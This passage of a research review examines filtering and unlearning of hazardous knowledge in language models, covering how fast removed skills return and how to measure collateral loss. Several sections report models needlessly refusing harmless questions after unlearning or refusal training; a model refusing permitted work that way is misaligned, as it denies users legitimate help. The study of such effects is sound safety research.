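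The experiment may understate or overstate how well models can find an algorithm after unlearning. Zhao and colleagues began their unlearning with refusal training, so some failures may reflect a trained tendency to refuse, while some successes may come from leftover memory. Models seem to rely heavily on memory for these problems. Ordinary models' success rate fell by an average of 23 percentage points when the researchers stopped them from writing an algorithm's name. The unlearned models were also small, and a larger one might well find more of the algorithms.

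Yang (2025) proposes a stricter test in *Unlearning as Ablation*, where researchers also remove the intermediate results that lead to the target. That would be a better test of scientific discovery, but it would suit premise 3 less well because that premise is about models that keep the prerequisites.

### Evidence scattered through the training data

A model may also recover a withheld fact during training. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between well-known cities and five places with made-up names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. None of the known cities was within 2,000 kilometres of the place, and no fine-tuning document gave its real name. When asked to identify the places, the models named the right city 56% of the time without writing out any reasoning. They could also pick out the typical food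 of City 50337.

A filter that removes every statement of a fact can therefore leave enough evidence for a model to infer it. But each model read about 5,000 examples per city, all chosen to point to the answer, and had to match a new label to a place it already knew, such as Paris. That is easier than inferring something it had never seen. Other tasks were closer to this harder kind of inference. After training on pairs of inputs and outputs, models could often write down simple functions such as *x* + 14, though they struggled with more complicated ones.

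GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, so this ability may grow with model size. Treutlein and colleagues still thought 2024 models probably couldn't do the same with hazardous knowledge, which would take much more complex inference. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups their result with a finding that models can infer the behaviour they are being trained to display.

### Chess without check

Experiments that retrain a filtered model usually show how fast a skill returns, but not how much of that speed comes from the model's other knowledge. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) isolates the contribution of other knowledge, mainly using models trained to predict the next move in chess games. A player whose king is under attack is in check, and must move the king, capture the attacking piece or block the attack. Check occurs in about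 7% of positions. In most of the experiments, the models could read the replies to check but did not learn to predict them, as in one of Rathi and Radford's methods. Marosi and Antal also trained some models only on games without check.

A model with 64 million weights that had never trained on replies to check gave 48% of its probability to illegal moves that would have been legal if the king were not in check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. But among the legal replies alone, its most probable move was the one played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the fully trained model and 30% for a random choice. At the first check of a game, models trained only on games without a check chose the move played 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for fully trained models.

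These models could rank the legal replies almost as well as fully trained ones, but they often preferred an illegal move to all of them. Their good ranking may come largely from general chess skill, since a strong move is often strong whether or not it answers a check. Marosi and Antal therefore tested them on pairs of positions that offered the same two moves, with a different one legal in each position. Models that had never seen a check preferred the legal move in both positions in 65% of pairs at 9.7 million weights and 78% at 163 million, compared with 93–97% for fully trained models. A model that ignored the board would have scored zero, so the models that had never seen a check had evidently learned part of the rule from ordinary games.

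### Relearning the rule

The researchers then trained the models on replies to check until the models gave legal moves 60% of the probability. For the most advanced saved version of each model, this took at most 0.10–0.78% of the tokens that a model trained from scratch needs. Models with 9.7 million weights needed about seven training steps instead of about 900. The saved versions lacked some running statistics that training uses, so the researchers first ran 50 warm-up steps that included no replies to check. With those steps counted, the total was 3.1–7.5% of the tokens needed from scratch.

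A low percentage is expected, because a new model also has to learn the rest of chess. Also, 60% is well short of mastery. Fully trained models gave legal moves about 85–91%, and the most advanced 64-million-weight models already gave them 48% before the retraining.

To test whether the models were simply fast learners, Marosi and Antal invented a false rule. They scrambled the moves in one fixed way, so that the model had to predict a particular different move in place of each right reply. New models learned the true and false rules equally fast, to within 6%. Models that already played chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the false rule as for the true one, so they must have had knowledge specific to the true rule. General learning ability helped too. At 9.7 million weights, the most advanced models learned the false rule with about a tenth of the tokens that new models needed,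 and the true rule with less than a hundredth.

### Cheaper to restore as the model improves

The cost of restoring the skill fell as the models got better at predicting everything else. Let *s* be the amount by which a fully trained model with the same general ability exceeds the target level, measured in log odds (an increase of one multiplies the odds by about 2.7). In chess, once the fully trained model has reached the target, the cost as a share of the tokens needed from scratch is roughly

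10^(−0.53 − 1.12*s*).

This is 30% when *s* is 0, about 2% when *s* is 1, and about 0.2% when *s* is 2. Marosi and Antal found a similar fall in models trained on web text, about tenfold for each unit of *s*. The fall was about fourfold in models trained on SMILES, a way of writing molecules as strings of characters.

A filtered model's test score is a poor predictor of how easily the removed skill comes back. Among models that scored near the bottom, the score correctly predicted which of two models would need less training to restore 53% of the time, hardly better than chance, compared with 85% for *s*. One SMILES model gave the right symbol a probability of 0.0004 at points where it should have closed a ring of atoms. After two training steps on the missing material, the probability was 0.36.

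Over the same period, the filter can appear to be working better and better. If a model trains on a share *f* of a skill's examples, its odds of answering a check legally, divided by the odds for a fully trained model with the same general ability, are approximately

(*f* + τ) / (1 + τ).

Here τ is how much the rest of the training data contributes to the skill, relative to what the skill's own examples add. In chess, τ fell from about 0.15 to about 0.015 as the models improved. The odds for a model trained without examples of the skill therefore fell from about 13% of the fully trained model's odds to about 1.5%. That model still improved slowly, but the fully trained model improved much faster. The formula predicted the chess results closely and the capital-city results fairly well, but it did worse on other skills unless the researchers fitted it to each one.

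This explains two results from Rathi and Radford that are puzzling together. Their filter had a larger effect in larger models, but further training restored ordinary medical performance with less than 0.2% of the original number of tokens, and larger models needed a smaller percentage.

### What related knowledge contributes

Marosi and Antal also tested where τ comes from and found that most of the indirect help came from closely related material. Even when not in check, a player may not make a move that exposes their king to attack. When the researchers stopped the models from learning to predict moves in positions where this rule mattered, τ fell by 63%. Removing random groups of positions cut it by 33% or 19%, close to the share of positions removed. The models were small and each condition had two training runs, but the experiment provides causal evidence, which studies of students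 rarely provide.

Sceptics of selective removal would predict this result. To remove the remaining knowledge of check, a developer would have to withhold lessons on keeping the king safe, which every chess player needs. Even then, more than a third of the indirect help would remain.

Removing an apparent prerequisite from a finished model may do little to slow relearning. Another experiment tested this in chess, where escaping check seems to require knowing which squares the opponent attacks. The researchers found the part of the model's internal activity through which attacked squares influenced king moves and suppressed it while the model retrained. This removed 50–64% of that influence, but relearning took only 2.9% more tokens than when they suppressed a random part of the same size. The model may have used what was left of the signal or found another route.

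Help from related knowledge also has limits. Marosi and Antal trained a chess model that had never seen a check on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which can't be blocked because knights jump over other pieces. The probability the model gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% in other knight checks, but fell from 39% to 35% in positions where the only legal replies were blocks. Training on the same number of ordinary moves caused the same drop. Training on blocks raised the probability to 89% in those positions but didn't help with knight checks.

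"Answering check" is therefore at least two skills for this model, though a chess teacher might teach them together. This is mildly encouraging for developers, since restoring a harmless skill won't necessarily restore a related hazardous one. The evidence is thin, with one training run for each kind of reply and only 92 positions that required a block.

### Skills lost and skills never learned

How a model came to lack a skill also affects how much training it needs to learn it. Marosi and Antal compared models that had never trained on replies to check with models that had learned the skill and then lost it, either through further training without such replies or through gradient ascent or a method like RMU. Starting from the same level of performance, the models that had never had the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach the target.

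In models unlearned with gradient ascent, 12 steps of ordinary training brought back most of the skill, even though the training included no replies to check. The same training barely changed models that had never had the skill. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports the same effect in small networks, where an erased concept could return even though the new training data omitted it.

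Models that had never learned to close rings in SMILES needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens to learn it as models that had the skill removed. For making English verbs agree with their subjects, the ratio was 0.8 to 2.7, perhaps because the removal methods had not fully removed the skill. Small leaks in a filter also matter. Chess models that had trained on 3% of the replies to check later needed about a quarter as much retraining as models that had trained on none.

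### Capitals and a programming language

Marosi and Antal repeated the test on models with 7 billion weights trained on web text. They kept two models from learning to predict the city's name where a text gave a country's capital, then restored this training at different points. The target was a 20% probability for the right capital; fully trained models reached 33% and 39%. The table shows how many tokens the models needed to reach the target, as a share of the tokens that a fully trained model needed from scratch.

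| Training steps before capitals were restored | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 or fewer | Not reached by 35% | Not reached by 36% |
| 5,793 | 15% | 22% |
| 8,192 | 11% | 12% |
| 12,817 | 1.8% | 1.1% |

Models that had trained for 12,817 steps needed 12 times as many tokens to learn a scrambled list, which gave each country the wrong capital, as to learn the true list, compared with only 1.3 times as many for models starting from scratch. The trained models had probably learned much about which cities belong to which countries from the rest of the text, which they could still read in full. A model that has often seen Paris mentioned alongside French politics can more easily learn that Paris is the capital of France.

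Rust, a programming language, is a better test of expertise. The researchers filtered about 97% of the Rust out of the training text, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the rest. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for a model trained on unfiltered text. They then continued training the first model on unfiltered text.

| Part of the gap closed | Tokens after Rust returned | Tokens an unfiltered model needed from scratch | Cost | Cost with leftover Rust counted |
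|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 9.4 million | 450 million | 2.1% | 28% |
| Three quarters | 40 million | 1.2 billion | 3.4% | 13% |
| Nine tenths | 341 million | 2.6 billion | 13% | 18% |

The last column matters because the filter had let through 259,000 tokens of Rust. About 0.2% of the unfiltered text was Rust, so the model read only about 21,000 more tokens of it before closing half the gap. Most of the Rust it had read by then had come through the filter, and the headline figure of 2.1% understates how much Rust the recovery took. Smaller models with no Rust, astronomy or Chinese in their training data give a cleaner comparison. Eleven of the 12 closed half the gap after reading 1.9–7.5% as many tokens of the subject as an unfiltered model needed, and this share did not fall as the models got larger.

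The filtered model regained the ability to write working programs much more slowly than it regained Rust's vocabulary. At first, 18% of its programs compiled, meaning that the computer accepted them as valid Rust, compared with 45% of the unfiltered model's. After 126 million tokens, the filtered model had closed more than three quarters of the vocabulary gap, but only 20% of its programs compiled. That figure reached 37% after 500 million tokens, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model. Someone who tested only vocabulary could have concluded far too early that the skill had returned.

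### From chess and Rust to hazardous skills

Replying to check is close to the most favorable case for premise 3, because the rule is short and follows closely from the rest of chess, and the researchers had millions of correct examples. A hazardous skill that was only a small addition to ordinary science would probably come back as easily. One that required a long chain of choices might be more like the algorithms that Zhao and colleagues' models never found, at least for someone who could rely only on the model's own reasoning.

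Knowing Rust is more like professional expertise, since it combines many facts with the ability to write working code. But Rust resembles other programming languages, and plenty of examples are available online. Retraining a model on a hazardous skill also requires suitable text. A determined person could collect published papers that a filter had removed, but tacit knowledge that nobody has written down would be much harder to supply.

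The best direct evidence on hazardous knowledge is less alarming than the Rust results. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 300 million tokens of further training on the missing biology. Marosi and Antal note that this was only 0.055% of those models' original training, while the figure for their own Rust test was 13%. But only about one million of the 500 million tokens in the Rust test were Rust, so the biology models probably had far more material to relearn from. Nobody has yet run the same test on both skills. Dual-use biology may be harder to regain than Rust, or fine-tuning a finished model may work less well than resuming its original training.

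For open-weight models, the effort that matters is that of the first person to restore the skill. That person can publish the retrained weights, and everyone else can then get the skill by downloading them.

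## How collateral loss should be measured

In knowledge space theory, every extra step that a developer puts between a learner and a hazardous skill costs at least one other item. Developers therefore need to measure this collateral loss as well as how long a removal will last. For a single topic *c*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, define the change as

Δ(*c*) = *U*(original model, *c*) − *U*(changed model, *c*),

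where *U* is a score, such as the share of questions on the topic that a model answers correctly. The formula is simple, but it leaves open which topics to test and how to combine the results. It also takes for granted that the original model is the right one to compare with.

### What can go missing

If a developer removes the ability to calculate a reaction's yield from a model that teaches chemistry, the model might also lose a prerequisite, such as converting mass to moles, and with it another legitimate skill, such as preparing a dilution. A test of the basics would reveal the lost conversion, but only a test of laboratory work would show whether the model can still help with dilutions.

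A model can also keep two facts and lose the link between them. It may still correctly state that zinc dissolves in hydrochloric acid and that zinc is more reactive than hydrogen, but no longer identify the second fact as the reason for the first. Separate questions about the two facts would not reveal this loss.

Finally, the model may know how to prepare a dilution but refuse to explain it because the question mentions an acid. The user gets no help either way, but a needless refusal is easier to repair because the developer doesn't have to teach the model anything. A refusal looks like a wrong answer if researchers grade written answers, and they don't see it if they only compare the probabilities the model gives to options A to D.

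### Two models with the same average

Suppose a model scores 90% on every topic in a 100-topic test. One removal method lowers its score by 2 points in each topic. Another lowers its score by 50 points in four topics and leaves the rest unchanged. With either method, the model's average falls to 88%.

Suppose the four topics are reading formulas, using ratios, balancing equations and converting masses, and that a typical laboratory problem needs all four. If errors in the four are independent, the original model solves 0.9⁴, or 66%, of such problems. The model with the small, even loss solves 0.88⁴, or 60%, and the model with the loss concentrated in these topics solves 0.4⁴, or about 3%. The concentrated loss makes the model nearly useless for this work, even though both models have the same average.

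This calculation assumes the model solves the problem step by step. Language models sometimes solve hard problems while failing easy ones, so the second model might do better than 3%. A developer can find out only by testing the separate topics and the problems that combine them.

### Broad tests and nearby questions

In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025), Ko, Just and colleagues compared MMLU and other broad tests with questions close to the removed material. They tested a version of Zephyr-7B from which other researchers had removed hazardous biology with RMU. For the nearby questions, they took keywords from 200 of the biology documents and had a language model write harmless questions about them. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 10.

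| Test | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 58.5% | 57.4% |
| Easy school science (ARC-easy) | 81.3% | 81.2% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| Nearby questions (average mark out of 10) | 7.8 | 4.5 |
| Nearby questions given the lowest mark | 0% | 45.7% |

The broad tests showed almost no loss after the removal, yet nearly half of the nearby questions now got an incomplete or meaningless answer. If MMLU's 57 subjects counted equally, the 1.1-point drop in its average could come from a 31-point loss in each of two subjects. The format may also matter, since most of the broad tests are multiple-choice and the nearby questions required written answers.

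Tests of nearby knowledge depend heavily on where researchers draw the boundary, because anything they assign to the forget domain cannot count as collateral loss, however useful it is. Ko and colleagues started with 1,000 questions and kept 105. They discarded badly formed questions and any whose answer the removed documents might support, because the model was supposed to forget those answers. But the documents came from a medical archive and contained a lot of harmless text. A biologist would probably say some of the discarded questions test legitimate knowledge, so the true loss may be larger than measured. O'Brien and colleagues similarly left virology out of their tests of school and college biology.

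### Equal forgetting and equal compute

Researchers should compare the damage done by methods that have removed the same amount, because a method can avoid damage by removing nothing. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt measured damage at a fixed rise in the error on biology text. Shilov and colleagues instead plotted the loss on biology against the loss on other subjects throughout training. Plotting both losses also keeps researchers from mistaking general damage for successful removal of biology.

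Differences in loss are hard to interpret, because lowering the loss from 10 to 9 takes far less training than lowering it from 3 to 2. Shilov and colleagues therefore converted losses into computing power. They trained four ordinary models of different sizes and fitted the curve

ℓ = α*C*^(−β),

where ℓ is the loss and *C* is the computing power used in training. They fitted it separately for biology, for the neighbouring subjects (medicine, chemistry and earth science) and for distant subjects such as history. Solving for *C* gives the computing power that an ordinary model would need to match a changed one. The penalty is how far this falls short of the power used for the full ordinary model.

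| Method | Penalty in biology | Penalty in neighbouring subjects | Penalty in distant subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out biology | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filtering out biology and its neighbours | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The 38% means that an ordinary model would have done as well in the neighbouring subjects with 38% less computing power. This is easier to understand than a difference in loss, and it shows damage that the 5% for distant subjects doesn't reflect. Differences between high percentages are easy to underestimate. An ordinary model would need five times as much computing power to match a model with a 95% penalty as to match one with a 99% penalty.

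A penalty is still an average, so a few words that the model finds almost impossible to predict could account for most of a rise in loss. Shilov and colleagues checked for this in biology by examining the losses on individual words and word fragments, and found that the rise was spread widely, which is reassuring about the removal. They do not report the same check for medicine or chemistry, where an uneven rise could mean that the model had become much worse at particular topics.

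### Loss by distance from the target

Rinberg and colleagues wanted to measure the damage that lies between the removed questions and a general test such as MMLU. They had a language model name the topic behind each biology question in the WMDP benchmark, which gave 584 topics. For each topic, they found the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles and had the language model write questions about them, 352,961 in all. They then averaged Δ over all the topics at a given distance *x* from the target:

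*R*(*x*) = average of Δ(*c*′) over topics *c*′ at distance *x*.

The result is a curve, so a reader can see whether the damage is confined to closely related topics or reaches distant ones too.

The researchers drew such curves for eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B, and all eight did the most damage near the target. With ELM, which trains a model to answer as if it had never known the subject, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance. With GradDiff and TAR, it stayed far below the original model's at every distance. An earlier evaluation of the same models with MMLU had found minimal losses.

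The models did much worse on the WMDP questions themselves than on questions about the most similar articles. Rinberg and colleagues interpret this gap as evidence that the methods suppress particular phrasings and leave the underlying knowledge largely in place, though a developer might see it as a sign of precise removal. Some of the gap may also arise because the article questions are easier, since Wikipedia articles tend to contain more general facts than WMDP. High scores on nearby topics are reassuring only if the developer has separate evidence that the target knowledge is gone.

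The curve's main weakness is that it measures how similar topics are rather than whether one depends on another. For the herbicide Agent Orange, the most similar article was about a music album of that name, and blood oranges came sixth. An article about ratios probably looks nothing like one about chemical yields, even though calculating a yield requires ratios. The loss of a basic prerequisite could therefore appear far out on the curve, where a reader would mistake it for random damage.

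Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that some damage is unavoidable because the target shares building blocks with other knowledge, while some occurs only because two topics often appear together in the training text. Their curve can't separate these causes. Small differences in distance are also not very meaningful. Paid volunteers who judged which of two topics was closer to a third agreed with the ranking 85–97% of the time when one was very close and the other distant, but only about half the time when both were distant.

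The answer key is also uneven, with B or C correct for 82% of the questions. Rinberg and colleagues point out that the original and changed models face the same questions, so this shouldn't affect the comparison. But a badly damaged model that always chose C would still score 44%, which would make the damage look smaller than it is.

It is unclear how far a curve for one model applies to another. ELM's curves were nearly identical across four model families, and RMU's were nearly identical on Llama-3-8B and Zephyr-7B. But Diamant and colleagues found that RMU lowered Llama-3-8B's MMLU score by 20 points and Zephyr-7B's by only one. Different settings may explain the disagreement, because the damage changes as unlearning continues. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell steadily under RMU, whereas under ELM it fell sharply and then partly recovered.

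### Searching for unexpected gaps

A fixed list of questions can only reveal losses that someone thought to look for. Ko and colleagues therefore also trained a language model to write questions that expose failures in the unlearned model. They rewarded it more when a valid question got a worse answer, and added a bonus for variety so that it would not keep writing the same question.

The study counts a failure as a knowledge hole if the question is well formed, the original model answers it well, the unlearned model answers it badly, and the removed material does not contain the answer. A search for these failures found 75 sufficiently different questions for the RMU model. One was simply how virology relates to other sciences, such as medicine and biochemistry. The original model averaged 7.7 out of 10 on the 75 questions, and the unlearned model got the lowest mark on 98.7% of them.

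The researchers kept only questions that had earned the top reward, so the 98.7% figure doesn't apply to ordinary questions. The search shows that such gaps exist and gives examples. The 45.7% for nearby questions is a better guide to how common the gaps are, because the researchers wrote those questions without seeing how the unlearned model would answer.

Repairing the gaps was difficult. Ko and colleagues further trained a different model, which had unlearned answers about topics such as drugs and weapons, on the questions it had failed. After one form of training, the model no longer got the lowest mark on any of the known questions, but it gave harmful answers 90% of the time. After a gentler form, it gave harmful answers only 10% of the time, but a new search found questions on which it got the lowest mark 65.5% of the time.

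The researchers also tried adding the failed questions to the material to be kept and repeating the unlearning from the start. The share of nearby questions with the lowest mark fell from 38.5% to 8.1% after the first round, rose to 65.2% after the second, and fell to 27.6% after the third. New searches after each round found as many failures as before, so a developer who stopped after the first would have wrongly thought the problem nearly solved. Good results on questions used for a repair are therefore weak evidence that the model is sound elsewhere.

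*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to models that read both pictures and text. Its definition of a hole includes refusals, so a count of holes could include needless refusals as well as lost knowledge. The paper also notes that a hole can arise from the combination of a picture and a question. Separate tests of the model's vision and knowledge might miss such a hole.

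### Facts that survive without the links between them

Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, found signs of a similar problem with scientific explanations. They tried to make language models forget claims from research papers, including 170 claims from 76 computer-science papers. They also tested knowledge the models should have kept, such as background in the same papers and claims from cited papers.

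Some of Paul and colleagues' questions gave an assertion and a reason, and asked whether each was true and whether the reason explained the assertion. After unlearning, the models often judged correctly that both statements were true but wrongly denied that the reason explained the assertion. The researchers conclude that the models kept the facts but lost some of the connections between them.

This conclusion comes from reading the models' answers, and the researchers do not count how often it happened. Their error counts do show more mistakes on assertion-and-reason questions. After one removal method, a 7-billion-weight model called OLMo wrongly answered 94 of 152 assertion-and-reason questions about background in the same papers, compared with 14 of 126 true-or-false questions and none of 129 multiple-choice questions. The researchers give no such breakdown for the original model, which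 may also have found assertion-and-reason questions hard. But the original model made only 69 mistakes on all 418 background questions, so mistakes on assertion-and-reason questions must have risen by at least 25. The same method lowered the model's MMLU score by only about two points.

The experiment also shows that measured loss can depend on how questions are worded. Paul and colleagues wrote two sets of questions about each claim and used only one set for unlearning. OLMo's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 58.2% on that set but only from 89.2% to 88.2% on the other, so the model had evidently not forgotten the claims. Apparent collateral loss could be misleading in the same way, so a single failed question is weak evidence that a model has lost a piece of legitimate knowledge.

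### Harmless uses and needless refusals

*ConceptGuard* uses its pairs of harmful and harmless questions about the same concept to test whether a model can tell the two uses apart. A language model scores how harmful a model's answers are to the first kind of question and how helpful they are to the second. The difference is the separation score:

separation = helpfulness − harmfulness.

To make sure there was something to forget, the researchers first trained each model on both harmful and harmless answers. They then applied unlearning methods. For comparison, they also trained the original model on the harmless answers alone, and on the harmless answers together with refusals of the harmful questions. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

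| Version of the model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both kinds of answer | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Then unlearned with gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Then unlearned with RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on harmless answers alone | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Trained on harmless answers and refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

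Gradient ascent made the model almost harmless, but also less helpful than it was at the start. RMU kept most of the helpfulness but left more of the harm. The last two rows show roughly how much helpfulness is lost to needless refusal. Adding refusals to the training did not make the model less harmful, but its helpfulness fell from 0.67 to 0.48, probably because it began to refuse some harmless questions.

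The separation score can't replace the harmfulness and helpfulness scores behind it, because two models with nearly the same separation may not be equally good. The original Llama model, which was fairly harmless and not very helpful, had a separation of 0.18. Qwen-2.5-32B, a larger model, had a separation of 0.17 after training on both kinds of answer, but its harmfulness was 0.54 and its helpfulness was 0.71.

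An average over 68 concepts also hides large differences between them. On a small Qwen model, three of the four unlearning methods separated harmful from harmless uses better for automation than for almost any other concept. On Llama, automation was among the three concepts with the worst separation for all four methods. The paper concludes that separation depends more on the concept and the model than on the method. Rinberg and colleagues concluded that how damage varies with distance depends mainly on the method. Both can be right, because the method could determine how far damage spreads while the model determines which concepts it affects.

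The benchmark covers harms such as fraud and disinformation but not catastrophic ones such as bioterrorism. Another weakness is that GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers and GPT-5 wrote the harmless ones. A method that appears to separate two uses of a concept might therefore be separating two writing styles instead.

Other tests measure unnecessary refusal directly. *ConceptGuard* describes XSTest, which has 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones, and OR-Bench, which has 80,000 requests designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. These tests can detect excessive refusal, but a model that answered every safe request with nonsense would still pass.

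The way a developer removes knowledge can affect how well the model later learns to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained with medical words blanked out refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. A developer who measured only what these models know would miss this difference.

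Rathi and Radford think their models learned to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. In support of this, the filtered models' internal activity differed clearly between medical text and other text, but not between text about nerves and text about infections. A developer who wanted such a model to refuse questions about one branch of medicine but answer questions about another would probably get many needless refusals.

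### What to compare the model with

Comparing the modified model with the original is most natural for users, who want to know what their model can no longer do. It is also the only comparison available to someone who has just the weights of those two models. But it doesn't separate damage done by the removal method from the loss of legitimate knowledge that the model could only have learned from the removed text.

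A model trained without that text makes the distinction possible. In *ConceptGuard*, unlearning with RMU raised the Llama model's separation from −0.06 to 0.31, a large improvement but only half that of the model that never saw the harmful answers. The unlearned model scored 0.52 on helpfulness and the other model 0.67, which suggests that much of the remaining shortfall was avoidable. This comparison required little training because the harmful answers came from a short round of fine-tuning. For knowledge acquired in pretraining, the developer would have to train a second model from scratch.

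Developers who filter training data must also decide whether to replace what they remove, and with what. In their experiment, Shilov and colleagues replaced the filtered articles with extra articles on other subjects, which explains the negative penalties (improved performance) in distant subjects. An average over all subjects could even have risen while performance in chemistry got worse.

The extra text also affects the neighbouring subjects. The model trained without biology articles was trained on more chemistry and medicine text than the ordinary model, yet it still had a 7% penalty in those subjects. Removing the biology articles without adding other text would therefore probably have caused a larger penalty. Training the filtered model for fewer steps, with no replacement text, would overstate the loss, because the model would do worse at everything for lack of training. A developer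 who plans to replace the filtered text should test a model trained with the replacement, but should not attribute the resulting improvement to the filter.

### Which items are lost, and what comes next

Knowledge space theory would replace a single score with a list of the items a model can still do. Suppose two models could once do all six items in the school chemistry example. The first can no longer balance equations or find yields, and the second can no longer find yields or prepare dilutions. Both score four out of six, but the first must relearn how to balance equations before it can find yields, whereas the second still has the prerequisites for both of its missing skills. The theory's inner and outer fringes would record this difference, and a developer could use them to decide which legitimate skills to restore first.

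None of the removal experiments by Ko, Rinberg, Paul, Shilov, Rathi and their colleagues reports its results in this way, and neither does *ConceptGuard*. They give scores by subject, distance, type of question or concept. *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* applies a map of prerequisites to eight language models, but nobody had removed a skill from any of them.

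Its results are also the main reason for caution, because a correct answer was much weaker evidence of the prerequisites in models than in students. If a model could calculate yields but not balance equations, an examiner who relied on a prerequisite map based on students would wrongly infer from its correct yields that it could also balance equations.

Developers can partly avoid this problem by testing every item. The theory's founders had to infer what students know from a few answers because students get tired, but a model can answer thousands of questions, each in several wordings. This would give developers a reliable list of what the model has lost, even without a map.

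A low score doesn't reliably show how much training a model needs to regain a skill, so a developer would have to retrain copies of the model to find out which skills come back easily. The removal may also have changed which skills depend on which. A model that once worked out yields step by step might afterwards rely on remembered answers, so a map of these dependences made before the removal would no longer be accurate.

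## What developers have tried in released models

AI companies rarely disclose what they have removed from a released model, and even more rarely what else the model lost. A researcher quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) said companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have the resources to filter their training data but keep the details of pretraining secret because of competition and copyright concerns.

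OpenAI wrote that it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. It reused filters it had made for GPT-4o, an earlier closed model, so it evidently thought they were worth using again. To measure what the filters did, a developer has to train a second model without them and compare the two on both hazardous questions and the biology a student needs.

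### Anthropic's case against filtering

In early 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had decided that filtering was not the right approach to chemical and biological weapons. Wei acknowledged that filtering is appealing because a model that knows little about a dangerous subject can't help much with it, even if someone steals the weights or "jailbreaks" the model with a prompt that gets past its safeguards.

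According to Wei, removing only information directly related to these weapons had relatively small effects on models' abilities in biology and chemistry. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought Anthropic could have made more progress with more research, but would probably have had to remove a very broad range of material from both subjects. That would have made the models much less useful for science, and the company wasn't sure the lower risk would be worth it.

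This is close to the argument that removal is impossible. If premise 3 is true, narrow filtering should have little effect, because a model that still knows the rest of chemistry can easily work out what is missing. If premise 2 is true, broad filtering should damage legitimate work. But a narrow filter that misses many documents would also have little effect, even if the model couldn't work out the missing material itself. Even small leaks can matter, as they did in Marosi and Antal's chess experiments.

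Wei's post gives no figures for either kind of filtering. The harm to science was a prediction, based on what Wei thought a more effective filter would have to remove. Wei also predicted that filtering would become less effective as models do more research with tools such as web search and rely less on what they learned in training. Wei added that Anthropic had also tried filtering but had not gained enough assurance against misuse. The post doesn't explain what that filter covered or how much assurance would have been enough.

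Chen and colleagues had written more favourably about filtering at Anthropic in August 2025, and one reader of Wei's post wondered what had changed. Their filter removed a third of the model's above-chance score on hazardous questions. That is encouraging as a research result, but it left most of the measured knowledge in place, so perhaps not much had changed.

Wei's team may also have needed a much larger reduction. Another participant in the discussion wrote that Anthropic had filtered some weapons-related data for Claude Opus 4, hoping to keep the model below the level of risk at which the company requires stronger safeguards. The filtered model was not conclusively below that level. The participant understood Wei to be asking whether filtering could keep later models below it even when they had tools. A filter can lower a test score by a third without keeping a model below that level.

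### What was missing from the account

One of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance* replied to Wei. It was probably O'Brien, since the reply mentions the plans of Geodesic Research, a safety laboratory O'Brien is building. The researcher was glad Wei had shared the company's experience, but wanted more evidence before anyone changed their mind about filtering.

The researcher most wanted to know how much neighbouring dual-use knowledge the models had lost for a given reduction in dangerous capability. Without that measurement, Wei's "mixed results" could mean several things. If broad filtering barely reduced either the neighbouring knowledge or the dangerous capability, the filter was probably poor. If it greatly reduced the neighbouring knowledge but not the dangerous capability, the filter was removing the wrong material, or the models had another way to acquire the skill. If it greatly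 reduced both, Wei would have good evidence that the two are hard to separate.

The researcher also asked whether Anthropic had used a simple list of forbidden terms or a filter with several stages, and whether it had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. The researcher then asked whether the tests used textbook-style questions or practical, multi-step tasks designed by experts. A model can lose facts that a multiple-choice test covers and still be good at finding and combining information.

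The reply's most practical suggestion was to add other text in place of what a filter removes. The researcher wrote that in *Deep Ignorance*, replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology text prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. This makes sense, because a specialised paper on a dangerous subject also contains a lot of ordinary cell biology, which a model can learn just as well from other documents. But extra textbook biology can't replace a specialist technique that appears only in the flagged papers. If Anthropic didn't add such text, it may have overestimated how much useful science a model must lose to filtering.

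The researcher cited the *Deep Ignorance* results to argue that a filtered model can keep a college-level understanding of biology. That level would be enough for most users but not for a professional biologist. The results also come from multiple-choice tests of models far smaller than Anthropic's.

Nobody in this discussion had published measurements on models as large as the leading ones. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering became more effective with scale, but their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters. Another participant suspected that filtering would matter less in more capable models, because they could infer what was missing. The *Deep Ignorance* researcher said that Geodesic Research and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, lacked the computing power to study how the effects of filtering change with scale, but hoped to do so in 2026.

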